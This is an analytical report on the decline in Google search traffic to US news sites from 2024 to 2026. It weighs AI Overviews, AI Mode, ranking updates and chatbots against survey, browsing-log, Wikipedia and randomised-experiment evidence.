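| US news sites, by rank in July 2026 | Search visits, July 2024 to July 2025 | Search visits, July 2025 to July 2026 | All visits, July 2024 to July 2025 | All visits, July 2025 to July 2026 |
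|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | −18% | −16% | −20% | −15% |
| 11th to 20th | −35% | −17% | −26% | −14% |

*Changes for the earlier year are calculated from rounded percentages.*

At the ten biggest sites, search visits fell at almost exactly the same rate as total visits in both years, so the decline was not limited to search. Either people were reading less news on these sites in general, or something else was reducing their other traffic at about the same rate. In the next group of sites, search visits fell considerably faster than other visits in the first year, so part of that decline was specific to search.

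Any comparison that starts in July 2024 exaggerates the decline, because that was an extraordinary month for American news, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Search visits to the ten biggest sites were only 11% lower in July 2026 than in July 2023. Tobitt used the 50 biggest sites of July 2026, which understates the decline because it leaves out any publisher that had lost enough readers to drop off the list.

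The averages also combine sites whose search traffic changed very differently. CNN's monthly search visits fell by 61% in two years, from 124.4 million to 48.4 million, and the New York Post's halved. Search visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by thousands of independent writers, almost quadrupled in three years.

Total visits were still falling in the latest data. Flynn and Fischer published a Similarweb chart showing a 30% drop in visits to top American news sites between November 2024 and August 2026. The chart's numbers are in the tens of millions, far below Press Gazette's totals, perhaps because they are averages, so only the percentage is useful here. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 10 of the 50 biggest English-language news sites increased their visits in October 2026.

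### Google's claim that clicks were stable

On August 6, 2025, eight days before Press Gazette's article, Google published *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). In it, Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that total clicks from unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, meaning clicks after which the user does not quickly go back to the results. She rejected outside reports of dramatic declines, saying they were often based on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before Google's AI features.

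Reid's post gave no figures for any of this, including the number of clicks in either year. Reid also did not define "relatively stable" or separate news from other kinds of site. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* criticized the post for leaving out who was winning and losing, and how many searches led to a click. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim directly.

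The total number of clicks Google sends to websites could hold steady even if news sites lost a third of their search traffic, because news sites receive only a small part of those clicks. If they received 5 of every 100, a one-third fall would remove fewer than 2 of the 100, and a modest gain by other sites would offset it. Reid wrote that traffic was moving between sites as people increasingly chose forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand posts. The growth of Substack and Reddit fits that description. Tobitt noted that Reddit's growth followed a boost to its visibility in Google's results from February 2024.

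More searches can also offset fewer clicks per search. If people make 10% more searches but click 10% less often per search, total clicks fall by only 1%. Reid said people were searching more than ever. That would keep Google's total clicks steady but might not help a newspaper, since the extra searches may have nothing to do with news.

The best outside check is Similarweb's estimates for 1,000 websites of all kinds, published by Digiday. Search engines sent these sites 12 billion visits worldwide in June 2024 and 11.2 billion in June 2025, a decline of 6.7%. Google might well call that relatively stable. The decline is much smaller than the drop of more than a fifth that Similarweb estimated for American news publishers over nearly the same period, which supports Reid's point that the losses were uneven. But 1,000 sites are a tiny part of the web, and the estimate includes search engines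 other than Google.

Reid's statement also came too early to contradict the one-third fall, because it described the year to the summer of 2025, before Google's combined share of publishers' traffic dropped. It's unclear whether Reid's total included Discover, which was still growing then.

The claim about quality clicks is even less relevant to what Chartbeat measured. If a reader opens an article, finds the score of a match and goes straight back to Google, that visit is not a quality click by Reid's definition. Chartbeat still counts the page view, and the publisher may earn money from its ads. Google could therefore send more quality clicks but fewer clicks overall. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* reports a later interview in which Reid said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, where someone grabs a quick fact and leaves. Publishers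 lose page views when those clicks disappear, even if Google considers them of little value.

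## The search features and ranking changes that are blamed

Chartbeat counted the readers Google sent to news sites, but its counts don't explain why the number fell. News coverage has blamed AI Overviews, AI Mode, changes to Google's ranking, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A change can explain the one-third fall only if it affected many of the searches that used to bring people to news sites and its effect grew between November 2024 and November 2025. A change already fully in place in November 2024 would have lowered both of Chartbeat's counts equally, so it would not show up in the comparison.

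### How an AI Overview uses news sites' pages

Google produces its overviews with a custom version of its language model, Gemini, which works from pages the search engine has just retrieved. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a program to enter 55,393 searches trending in the United States into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, and saved the 7,583 overviews that appeared. The median overview cited eight pages. YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram received the most citations, followed by USA Today with 2.8% of the total. About 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so an overview sometimes gives a publisher a first-page link it would not otherwise have had.

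Google added source links to the right of the overview and then, in October 2024, inside its text, TechRepublic reported. Google said the new designs sent more traffic to the linked sites than the earlier ones had. Google was comparing overview designs, so its statement doesn't show whether a site gets more or fewer visits than it would from a results page with no overview.

The summary also pushes other links down the page. Shehata reported in *The NewzDash 2025 Study* (2025) that when a news search produced an overview, Top Stories was usually missing or further down, sometimes near the bottom. Users can't turn overviews off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but they can choose a "Web" filter after each search to see plain links.

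### How far overviews had spread

Google introduced AI Overviews to American users in May 2024 and added six countries that August, including the United Kingdom, India and Japan. On October 28, *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* (Venkatachary, 2024) announced an extension to more than 100 countries. By mid-2025 the feature was available in about 200.

Overviews had been running in the United States for about six months when Chartbeat's comparison began, so the timing of their launch there fits the one-third fall poorly. However, they became more common during 2025. Semrush, a search-marketing company that tracks a large set of keywords, found overviews for 6.49% of them in January, 24.61% in July and 15.69% in November, according to the marketing agency Stan Ventures.

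Semrush's figure peaked in July, at about the time when, according to Chartbeat, the decline in search traffic became especially sharp. The two correspond less closely in the autumn, because Semrush's figure had fallen by more than a third by November but search traffic to news sites had not recovered.

Newman's figure is that AI Overviews appear on about 10% of American results, and a footnote in the Reuters Institute's report gives a range of 10% to 15%. Other counts from the same period are somewhat higher. Ahrefs, another search-marketing company, found overviews on 20.5% of 146 million results pages, according to *Google AI Overviews Appear on 21% of Desktop Search Queries*. Coverage has grown much since then. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives July 2026 figures of 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. The highest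 estimate, 86.7% in April 2026, comes from Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appears*.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | January 2025 | Tracked keywords | 6.5% |
| Semrush | July 2025 | Tracked keywords | 24.6% |
| Semrush | November 2025 | Tracked keywords | 15.7% |
| Ahrefs | Published November 2025 | 146 million results pages | 20.5% |
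| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending US searches | 13.7% |
| Peec AI | April 2026 | 500,000 prompts | 86.7% |
| Similarweb | July 2026 | Searches of all kinds | 43% |
| Semrush | July 2026 | Searches of all kinds | 48% |

These estimates differ so much largely because whether an overview appears depends on how people phrase a search. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of the rest and 3.4% of two-word searches. Peec AI's prompts are presumably closer to what people ask a chatbot than to what they type into Google.

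A keyword list can also overstate how often people see overviews. It counts each phrase once, however often people type it, so it gives too little weight to short, very popular searches. The effect was mild in the trending searches, where the share with an overview rose from 13.7% to 16.0% when Xu and colleagues counted each repeated search only once.

Overviews are hard to blame for the whole one-third fall on any of the 2025 figures. If an overview halves the clicks that a search sends to news sites, which is within the range of published estimates, overviews would have had to spread within a year to searches that supplied two-thirds of news sites' search visits to cause that fall. Spreading to searches that supplied 15% of those visits would have reduced search traffic by about 7.5%.

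Some publishers were more exposed. Press Gazette reported that 32 of the 100 keywords bringing the most search traffic to Mail Online triggered overviews in May 2025. Assuming each keyword brought the same number of visits, halving the clicks from those 32 would have reduced traffic from the 100 keywords by 16%, even if none of the 32 had triggered overviews in November 2024. That is a serious loss, but only about half the average fall.

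American news sites lost 38% of their search traffic while European sites lost 17%, and overviews were more common in the United States. According to Shehata, they appeared on 3.47% of trending news searches there in mid-2025, compared with 1.30% in the United Kingdom and 0.95% in Germany. But much of the gap in traffic losses comes from the high American starting point. Measured from May 2023, a year before overviews launched, the losses are 22% and 17%. France would be a better test of whether overviews caused the losses, because Peec AI found no overviews there in April 2026, but the Reuters Institute's charts treat Europe as a single region.

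### Whether hard news was exempt

Google was limiting overviews on news within weeks of the American launch. In May 2024 it published *AI Overviews* to explain some early mistakes, and wrote there that it already had strong guardrails for news and aimed not to show overviews for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026), Jaffer Zaidi, who runs Google's partnerships with news publishers, told a conference a year later that overviews were "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries".

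The caution about facts was reasonable. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims in overviews with the pages cited for them and found that 4.1% either contradicted a cited page or relied on pages that disagreed with each other.

Google's ranking system identifies searches for which people want something new. Barry Adams, a search consultant for publishers, suggested in 2024 that these searches could not trigger an overview (Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024)).

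NewzDash's tracking broadly supports the claim for 2025. The company checked trending news searches every 15 minutes and found overviews on fewer than 1% of those about national news, world news, sport or entertainment. The overviews tended to appear six to nine hours after a major event. For a basketball game between the Indiana Pacers and the New York Knicks, searches peaked at about 10 p.m. and the overview appeared between 2 and 3 a.m., when most people who wanted the result had presumably already looked it up.

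The exemption has since weakened. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (March 2026) reported new NewzDash figures that were many times higher in most sections.

| Subject of search | NewzDash, June 2025 | NewzDash, March 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 17.3% | 60.5% | 26.6% |
| Technology | 6.6% | 38.2% | 18.5% |
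| Business | 2.2% | 36.6% | 26.2% |
| Entertainment | 0.2% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Sport | 0.5% | 21.5% | 9.8% |
| World news | 0.3% | 16.9% | – |
| National news | 0.9% | 14.4% | 7.5% (politics) |

*All figures are for searches in the United States, except that the country behind NewzDash's 2026 figures is not certain.*

NewzDash may have chosen its searches differently in the two years, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The independent figures from Xu and colleagues are lower than NewzDash's 2026 figures but far above its 2025 figures. Overviews still appeared least often on searches for breaking news and major headlines, at 5.4% in NewzDash's March figures.

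Since June 2026, Google has also placed Top Stories inside some overviews instead of below them. Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reported that this happened on 15.5% of American and 17.5% of British results pages for trending news that had a Top Stories box. Links at the top of the page might recover some clicks, but Shehata told Tobitt that comparative click data did not yet exist.

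Newman's statement that hard news had largely escaped was therefore accurate for the period of the one-third fall, but it would now understate Google's effect on hard news. Less data supports Newman's examples of exposed content, which were weather forecasts, TV guides and horoscopes. Overviews appeared on only 7.4% of the trending searches in the Climate category, which probably includes many weather searches. Google has also shown its own weather forecasts above the links for years, so weather sites can lose readers to Google's page without AI being involved.

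Other subjects are more clearly exposed. Sistrix, a company that measures how visible websites are in search results, estimated AI Overview coverage for sections of large news sites in early 2026. Tobitt's *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the British figures as 72% for health, 47% for technology, 39% for travel and 5% for football. Adams told Tobitt that television, like sport, was less suited to AI summaries because the information changes so often, which is hard to reconcile with Newman's example of TV guides.

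If overviews caused much of the decline, traffic to breaking news should have held up better than traffic to other articles. Define Media Group found roughly this pattern. Clicks from unpaid search results fell 42% after Google expanded overviews in May 2025, while traffic to breaking news rose 103% between November 2024 and early 2026, according to MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows*. The two figures cover different periods, and wars and other major events drove some of the growth, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 42% fall was due to overviews.

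### AI Mode

Like an AI Overview, an AI Mode answer can draw on several related searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". A question about whether Lisbon or Rome is cheaper for a family weekend might trigger separate searches for flights, hotels and museum tickets in each city. An AI Mode answer replaces the usual list of results, which an overview leaves below it, so a newspaper's travel article could supply part of the answer and appear only as a citation.

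AI Mode arrived in the middle of the year that Chartbeat measured. PPC Land reports that Google started it in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, opened it to everyone in the United States on May 20 and expanded it to more than 40 further countries in October. The timing of the American launch matches the steeper decline from mid-2025 quite well.

AI Mode was probably too small to have caused much of that decline. In May 2026, Mohan wrote in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users and that its queries had more than doubled every three months since launch. If so, people made less than a quarter as many AI Mode queries in November 2025 as in May 2026. Google did not give the number of queries, so AI Mode's share of all searches in either month is unknown. In 2025 people also generally had to choose AI Mode,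 while AI Overviews appeared automatically.

Google removed much of that separation in May 2026, when it began letting users ask a follow-up question under an overview and continue in AI Mode. The change took effect worldwide on computers and phones, according to a post by Google's Robby Stein quoted by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). Google also introduced a search box that expands for long questions and accepts images, files and open browser tabs. In *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Google called the box its biggest upgrade in over 25 years and made a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default in AI Mode. These changes could affect publishers' traffic from 2026 onwards, but they came too late to have contributed to the one-third fall.

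In June 2026 Google began testing a setting that lets a site keep its pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) reported that Britain's competition regulator issued an order requiring such controls on the same day, and that the order's main obligations take legal force on December 3. Google says in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that opting out will not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results.

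Opting out won't show a newspaper what its traffic would be without AI summaries, because Google can still write an overview from other sites' pages and place it above the newspaper's link. The newspaper also loses its citation in the overview.

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes new reports that show site owners their impressions in AI answers, meaning how often their pages appear there, separately from ordinary results. Publishers did not have these reports in 2025, and impressions can't be used to work out how many people would have clicked if the AI answer had not been there.

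### Changes to Google's ranking

The Reuters Institute's chapter on search does not name any ranking update. The Guardian's story on the report, reprinted by Ammon News as *Publishers fear AI search summaries and chatbots mean ‘end of traffic era’*, linked the one-third fall to AI Overviews and chatbots "as well as changes to the search algorithms", but did not specify those changes in that passage. The suspicion that ranking changes contributed, which Newman also voiced in the Reuters Institute's podcast, is reasonable, but it needs evidence that they moved readers away from news sites as a group.

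Google's public record lists six ranking updates that were running at some point between the two Novembers. Spam updates change the systems that detect sites breaking Google's rules against manipulating its search results.

| Update | Start | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Core update | November 11, 2024 | 24 days |
| Core update | December 12, 2024 | 6 days |
| Spam update | December 19, 2024 | 7 days |
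| Core update | March 13, 2025 | 14 days |
| Core update | June 30, 2025 | 17 days |
| Spam update | August 26, 2025 | 27 days |

The November 2024 update was already under way during Chartbeat's starting month, so the first count includes some of its effect. The June 2025 update fits the timing best because it began just as the decline became steeper. It also seems to have been large. Bizibl's *12 Months of Google Algorithm Updates Summarized* describes it as one of the most impactful of the year and says that some sites hurt by earlier updates recovered.

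Google's record lists four announced updates in 2025, the last of them in December, down from seven in 2024 and nine in 2023. Chartbeat's data showed no decline in publishers' search traffic during 2024, when updates were more frequent. This makes it harder to blame the fall on an unusual run of updates, but it is only weak evidence in Google's favour, because one big update can matter more than several small ones and Google makes other changes without announcing them.

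Ranking changes also don't easily explain a fall in total search traffic, because they mostly move visits from one site to another. Suppose 1,000 people search for a new tax rule, and 300 click on the newspaper that ranks first. If an update puts a rival newspaper first, most of those clicks go to the rival. The first newspaper loses heavily, but if Chartbeat measures both, their combined total hardly changes. Chartbeat's total falls only if the clicks go to sites outside its sample, such as Reddit, YouTube, a government website or a newspaper that isn't a client, or if the new order is less useful and people click less.

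Such a shift is possible, since Similarweb estimated that search visits fell much more steeply at American news publishers than at websites in general. Ranking changes that favoured forums and video could explain part of the difference. So could weaker interest in news after the unusually eventful summer of 2024, or AI summaries that reduced search visits to publishers' health and lifestyle articles more than to their other articles.

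To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare where news sites ranked for the same searches before and after each update. If a site kept its position but lost clicks, ranking would not be to blame. Chartbeat's data can't be used for this comparison because its code records a reader's arrival but not where the link appeared on Google's page.

### ChatGPT and other chatbots

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by late 2025, but it supplied only 0.02% of the traffic in the data behind the Reuters Institute's charts, while Google Search supplied 7.3%. At those rates, a site with a million page views a month would get 73,000 from Google Search and 200 from ChatGPT. Its monthly page views from Google would have fallen by about 36,000 over the year, and ChatGPT's referrals would have replaced almost none of them. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that ChatGPT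 and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, both contributed a negligible share of visits to news sites in data from Comscore and Similarweb.

Chatbots could have cost news sites many visits even though they send few referrals. If someone asks ChatGPT about an election result instead of searching Google, and reads the answer without opening a link, a news site may lose a visit, but referral counts don't include lost visits.

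Google's own figures show no sign that people were abandoning its search engine. It said in May 2026 that searches had reached an all-time high in the previous quarter. Mohan named Google's AI features as the leading reason for the increase. The total may include many follow-up questions in AI Mode, so it could have risen even while people took some news questions elsewhere.

Chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause of a fall this large. For them to have caused it alone, people would have had to move about a third of the searches that led to news sites from Google to chatbots within twelve months. Even in June 2026, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* described the share of the public using chatbots directly for news as small but growing.

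## What click studies and experiments show about AI summaries

The best evidence of how many visits websites lose to AI Overviews comes from an experiment that hid overviews from randomly chosen people. Browsing records are the next best source. Surveys and traffic trends can't measure the loss, because they don't compare similar searches with and without an overview.

### Surveys and zero-click rates

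The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey in six countries, found that a third of people said they consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never do. The Decoder reported that in a later Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 19% said they always or often click from search engines to original sources and 4% said the same of chatbots. The chatbot figure is low partly because fewer people use chatbots for news. These answers depend on memory and on how each person interprets words like "consistently". They also can't show whether someone who ignores the sources would have clicked a link if Google had shown no AI answer.

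Similarweb's July 2025 report on publishers, *The Impact of Generative AI* (Naspe, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), uses browsing data to estimate how many American news searches end without a click. The share rose from 56% in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, to almost 69% a year later. The share that led to a click therefore fell from 44% to about 31%, a drop of about 30%. This is close to the one-third fall in search traffic, but it covers an earlier period, and the timing alone can't show that AI Overviews caused it.

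Press Gazette found a much smaller change in Similarweb's figures for the 100 biggest news sites. Across the 100 search terms that bring each site the most traffic, the average share of searches ending without a click (the zero-click rate) rose from 50.5% to 52.7%. People.com's rate fell from 66.2% to 65.6% even though 40 of its top 100 terms had AI overviews, while Mail Online's rose from 48% to 54.9% with fewer overviews. At 35 of the 100 sites, the zero-click rate was lower for searches with an overview than for the site's searches in general.

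Press Gazette suggested that people are more willing to click through to brands they know. The choice of search terms probably matters too, because a term that stops bringing a site clicks will drop off the list of that site's best terms.

### Pew's record of real searches

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, is based on software logs of every web page that 900 American adults opened that March, recorded with their consent. The logs didn't include the contents of Google's results pages, so Pew repeated all 68,879 different searches in April and found that about 18% produced an AI overview.

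People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, a relative difference of 47%. They clicked a source inside the overview on only 1% of visits, which is hard to reconcile with a third of people telling the Reuters Institute that they consistently click through. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

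Pew reran the searches weeks later, which is a particular problem for news. It counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link on the new results page. If someone searched for a storm on March 3 and opened that morning's report, the report would probably not have appeared in the April results, and Pew would have recorded that person as leaving Google for some other site. This may be one reason its click rates are so low. Breaking news rarely triggered overviews at the time, so most of the missed news clicks would belong to results pages without one. The true gap could therefore be wider than the one Pew reported, 8% with an overview and 15% without.

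The gap may also overstate the effect of overviews, because Google chooses which searches get one and may choose searches that lead to few clicks anyway. In Pew's data, overviews appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why" and on 53% of searches of ten words or more, but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Even without overviews, a search for "how many grams in an ounce" would produce fewer clicks than one for "bbc news". Google could show the number of grams at the top of the page long before it had AI summaries, while a person who types "bbc news" wants a website and will almost certainly click.

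Pew's researchers later tried to allow for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Their statistical model of the same data accounted for each search's length and grammar and for how often each person tends to click. In the model, the odds of a click were about half as high (0.51 times) when an overview appeared, almost the same as in the raw percentages (0.49 times).

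But that halving applies to the shortest searches. The gap narrowed as searches got longer, and for a ten-word search with a noun and a verb, the model's coefficients imply that the odds of a click were only about 30% lower with an overview. Long searches are the most likely to trigger an overview, so a halving may overstate the drop in clicks for many of them.

A query's length and grammar also don't reliably show what someone wants. The model does not distinguish "Boston weather" from "Boston Globe", although someone who types the second is much more likely to be looking for a website. Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that overviews caused the difference.

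Google dismissed Pew's study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported, but Google gave no click rates of its own in its statement. The searches of 900 people won't match everything people type into Google, so the exact percentages may be off, but an unrepresentative sample wouldn't by itself make people click half as often when an overview appears. A bigger limitation for this report is that only about 5% of the links in either kind of result went to news sites, so Pew's averages mostly describe other searches.

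### Wikipedia before and after the American launch

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of Google's AI overviews on Wikipedia traffic, using the fact that Google launched them in some countries well before others. American users got overviews by default in May 2024, and Google began introducing them in the European Union in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. If overviews reduce search traffic, an English article should have lost more visits after May 2024 than the same article in German or French.

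Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched 499,927 articles in English and German and calculated the average for each language.

| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If the English articles had fallen at the German rate, they would have received about 3,764 visits each. They received 3,559, so the estimated effect of the launch is a 5.45% loss. The estimate from nearly 531,000 articles in English and French is a 4.82% loss. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

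English articles lost 15.7% of their search visits, and German articles, whose readers mostly had no overviews, lost about two-thirds as much. Comparing only the English figures before and after the launch would have made the effect of overviews look almost three times as large as it was. The one-third fall in Chartbeat's data is also a before-and-after figure with no comparison group. So is the 8% yearly drop in human visits that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, blamed on AI, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia says AI is causing visitor numbers to plummet*.

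The method works only if English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without overviews. The two stayed close in the five months before the launch, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no effect when they tested a false launch date of March 2024. However, the estimated loss depends heavily on the comparison language, and is 16.5% when measured against Japanese articles. The researchers treat that result as support only for the direction of the effect, because Japanese readers differ more from English readers than German readers do, and the comparison had to stop before overviews reached Japan in August 2024. Anything else that changed English speakers' habits faster than German speakers' in 2024, such as a quicker move to ChatGPT, would also look like an effect of overviews.

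Southern (2026) reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure. Referrals are the right measure for comparing Wikipedia with Chartbeat's one-third fall, because that is also a fall in referrals, though they are an incomplete measure of Wikipedia's readership.

The 5% loss is an average that includes many visits overviews could not have affected, because most readers of English Wikipedia are outside the United States, some use other search engines, and many searches showed no overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 13%. That is a rough upper figure, because overviews also reached readers in other countries during 2024.

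*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that search referrals to news sites stayed stable from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to May 2024. This suggests that chatbots were not yet taking many search visits from publishers. It is weaker evidence that AI overviews caused the later fall, because Chartbeat found no decline during the rest of 2024 either, when Americans already had them.

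### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, decided at random who would see overviews, so that the groups with and without them would have similar people and searches on average. They recruited 1,065 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. All participants installed a Chrome extension and used Google on a desktop computer as usual for two weeks in January and February 2026.

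The extension deleted every overview for 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the space. It left Google unchanged for 396 people and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. It also recorded when Google returned an overview, including the ones it deleted, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches in the first two groups.

| Clicks to websites per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | Difference |
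|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| – overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | −47% |
| – overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 | none detectable |
| Searches that triggered no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | none detectable |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | −19% |

*Figures from the April 2026 draft, which covers 70,132 searches.*

A June revision put the loss at 39.8%, PPC Land reported. In that version, 73% of searches that triggered an overview ended without a click to a website when people saw the overview, compared with 54% when the extension hid it.

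The overviews very likely caused the difference. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Radsch (2026), who discussed Agarwal and Sen's paper at an academic seminar, adds in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the effect reversed when they switched the groups.

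Overviews took the most clicks from the first ordinary result. On searches where an overview would appear at the top of the page, that result got 0.23 clicks per search with the overview hidden and 0.12 with it shown. Links inside the overview made up for little of this loss, supplying only about 8% of clicks, Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket. People searched equally often in both groups, so extra searches did not replace the lost clicks.

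The extra visits that websites received without AI overviews were no more likely than other visits to end within ten seconds or with a press of the back button, and they lasted about as long. This counts against Liz Reid's argument that AI answers mostly remove "bounce" clicks.

The experiment's data can also test the main objection to Pew's study, that overviews tend to appear on searches that would bring fewer clicks anyway. Among people who saw Google unaltered, searches with an overview brought 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). Pew made the same kind of comparison. The 40% is very close to the 38% from the experiment's random comparison, so the kinds of searches that trigger overviews explained almost none of the gap. They may have explained more in Pew's data, because in March 2025 Google showed overviews on fewer searches and perhaps chose ones that were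 less likely to need a click.

These results make some of the larger claims less convincing. In the experiment, an overview raised the zero-click rate by 19 percentage points. At that rate, overviews would have had to spread to about two-thirds of news searches by May 2025 to produce the 13-point rise that Similarweb reported for those searches. But at that time NewzDash was finding overviews on fewer than 1% of trending searches about national news. Something else must explain most of the rise, perhaps a change in what people searched for or in Similarweb's panel.

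Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates for unpaid results fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with overviews, according to PPC Land. But click-through rates for ads on the same searches fell 68%, and Agarwal and Sen found that overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks, so other changes probably reduced clicks on Seer's searches as well. Ahrefs' estimates of the clicks lost by the top-ranking page, 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026, are easier to reconcile with the experiment, in which the first result lost 48%.

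The experiment did not include phones, where Radsch expects the losses to be worse. That is plausible because an overview fills more of a small screen, but it is still a guess. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the registered plan for the experiment, set a target of about 1,500 people, but the final sample was smaller. The participants were also people who take online studies and use Google a lot. Hiding overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search for those who said they were comfortable with AI tools and about 0.15 for the rest. If Prolific's users are more comfortable with AI than the average American, the experiment overstates the average loss.

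The AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search. Many of its members dropped out or installed another extension to get the ordinary results back, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to accept an AI answer. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### From clicks per search to total traffic

An overview can reduce clicks only on searches where it appears. For example, 1,000 searches might bring websites 600 clicks without overviews. If overviews appear on 100 of these searches and halve their clicks, those searches bring 30 clicks instead of 60, and the total falls by 5%, to 570. If they appear on 150, the total falls by 7.5%, to 555. At the 10% to 15% coverage that Newman reported, overviews would therefore explain less than a quarter of the one-third fall.

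The result depends on how many clicks an AI overview removes. The table uses the 40% from the experiment, the 47% gap in Pew's data and the 58% from Ahrefs. The Ahrefs figure covers only the top result, so it is probably too high for a whole page.

| Clicks lost when an overview appears | Total lost at 10% coverage | At 15% | At 41% | Coverage needed to lose 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 6% | 16% | 83% |
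| 47% | 5% | 7% | 19% | 71% |
| 58% | 6% | 9% | 24% | 57% |

The 41% column uses the share of searches that triggered overviews in the revised experiment, which also measured the total loss directly. People who saw overviews made 19% fewer clicks per search overall. Part of that came from the small difference on searches with no overview, which was probably chance, and without it the loss is about 16%. So overviews on two-fifths of searches reduced clicks to websites by roughly half as much as search traffic to news sites fell, and in most counts from 2025 overviews appeared on a smaller share of searches.

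Even these totals overstate how much overviews could have added to the one-third fall, because some searches already showed them in November 2024. The share Semrush measured rose by about 9 percentage points between January and November 2025, which would have reduced total clicks by 4% to 5% if each overview removed 40% to 50% of the clicks from a search. At the July peak, the reduction would have been 7% to 9%.

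### Why news sites may differ from the average

For a news site, the relevant coverage figure is the share of its own search clicks that come from searches with overviews, which can differ greatly from the average for all searches. Google does not publish the topics on which it shows or withholds overviews, as Xu and colleagues point out, so outsiders have to estimate coverage from samples.

Suppose a general newspaper gets 70% of its search clicks from breaking news and from people who type its name, and 30% from articles about health, travel and similar subjects. If overviews appear on almost none of the first group of searches and on 40% of the second, they affect 12% of its clicks. If those clicks halve, the newspaper loses 6% of its search traffic. A health magazine would lose 36% from the same halving if overviews appeared on 72% of the searches that bring it readers, which is Sistrix's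 estimate for British health coverage.

The experiment gives some support for treating searches for a newspaper's name separately. PPC Land reported that overviews clearly reduced clicks in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but had no detectable effect in searches for a particular website. The experiment included far fewer of the latter, so it could have missed a modest effect. Similarweb's figures for the New York Times fit the same pattern, although just six of the newspaper's top search terms triggered overviews. Of the searches with an overview, 25.2% ended without a click, compared with 40.1% of all searches for its top terms.

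The loss also depends on where a site ranks in the results. A newspaper that usually ranks first has far more clicks to lose when an overview appears above it than one that usually ranks eighth. News sites that rank well for health or consumer questions could therefore lose more than the average website, even if overviews don't affect traffic to their political coverage.

Agarwal and Sen did not report a separate result for news sites. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a randomised trial with newspaper readers. In late 2024, the Washington Post placed AI answers above its own site's search results for 10,922 of the 37,561 people in the trial. But those readers were already on the Post's website, so the trial can't show how many readers Google would have sent there.

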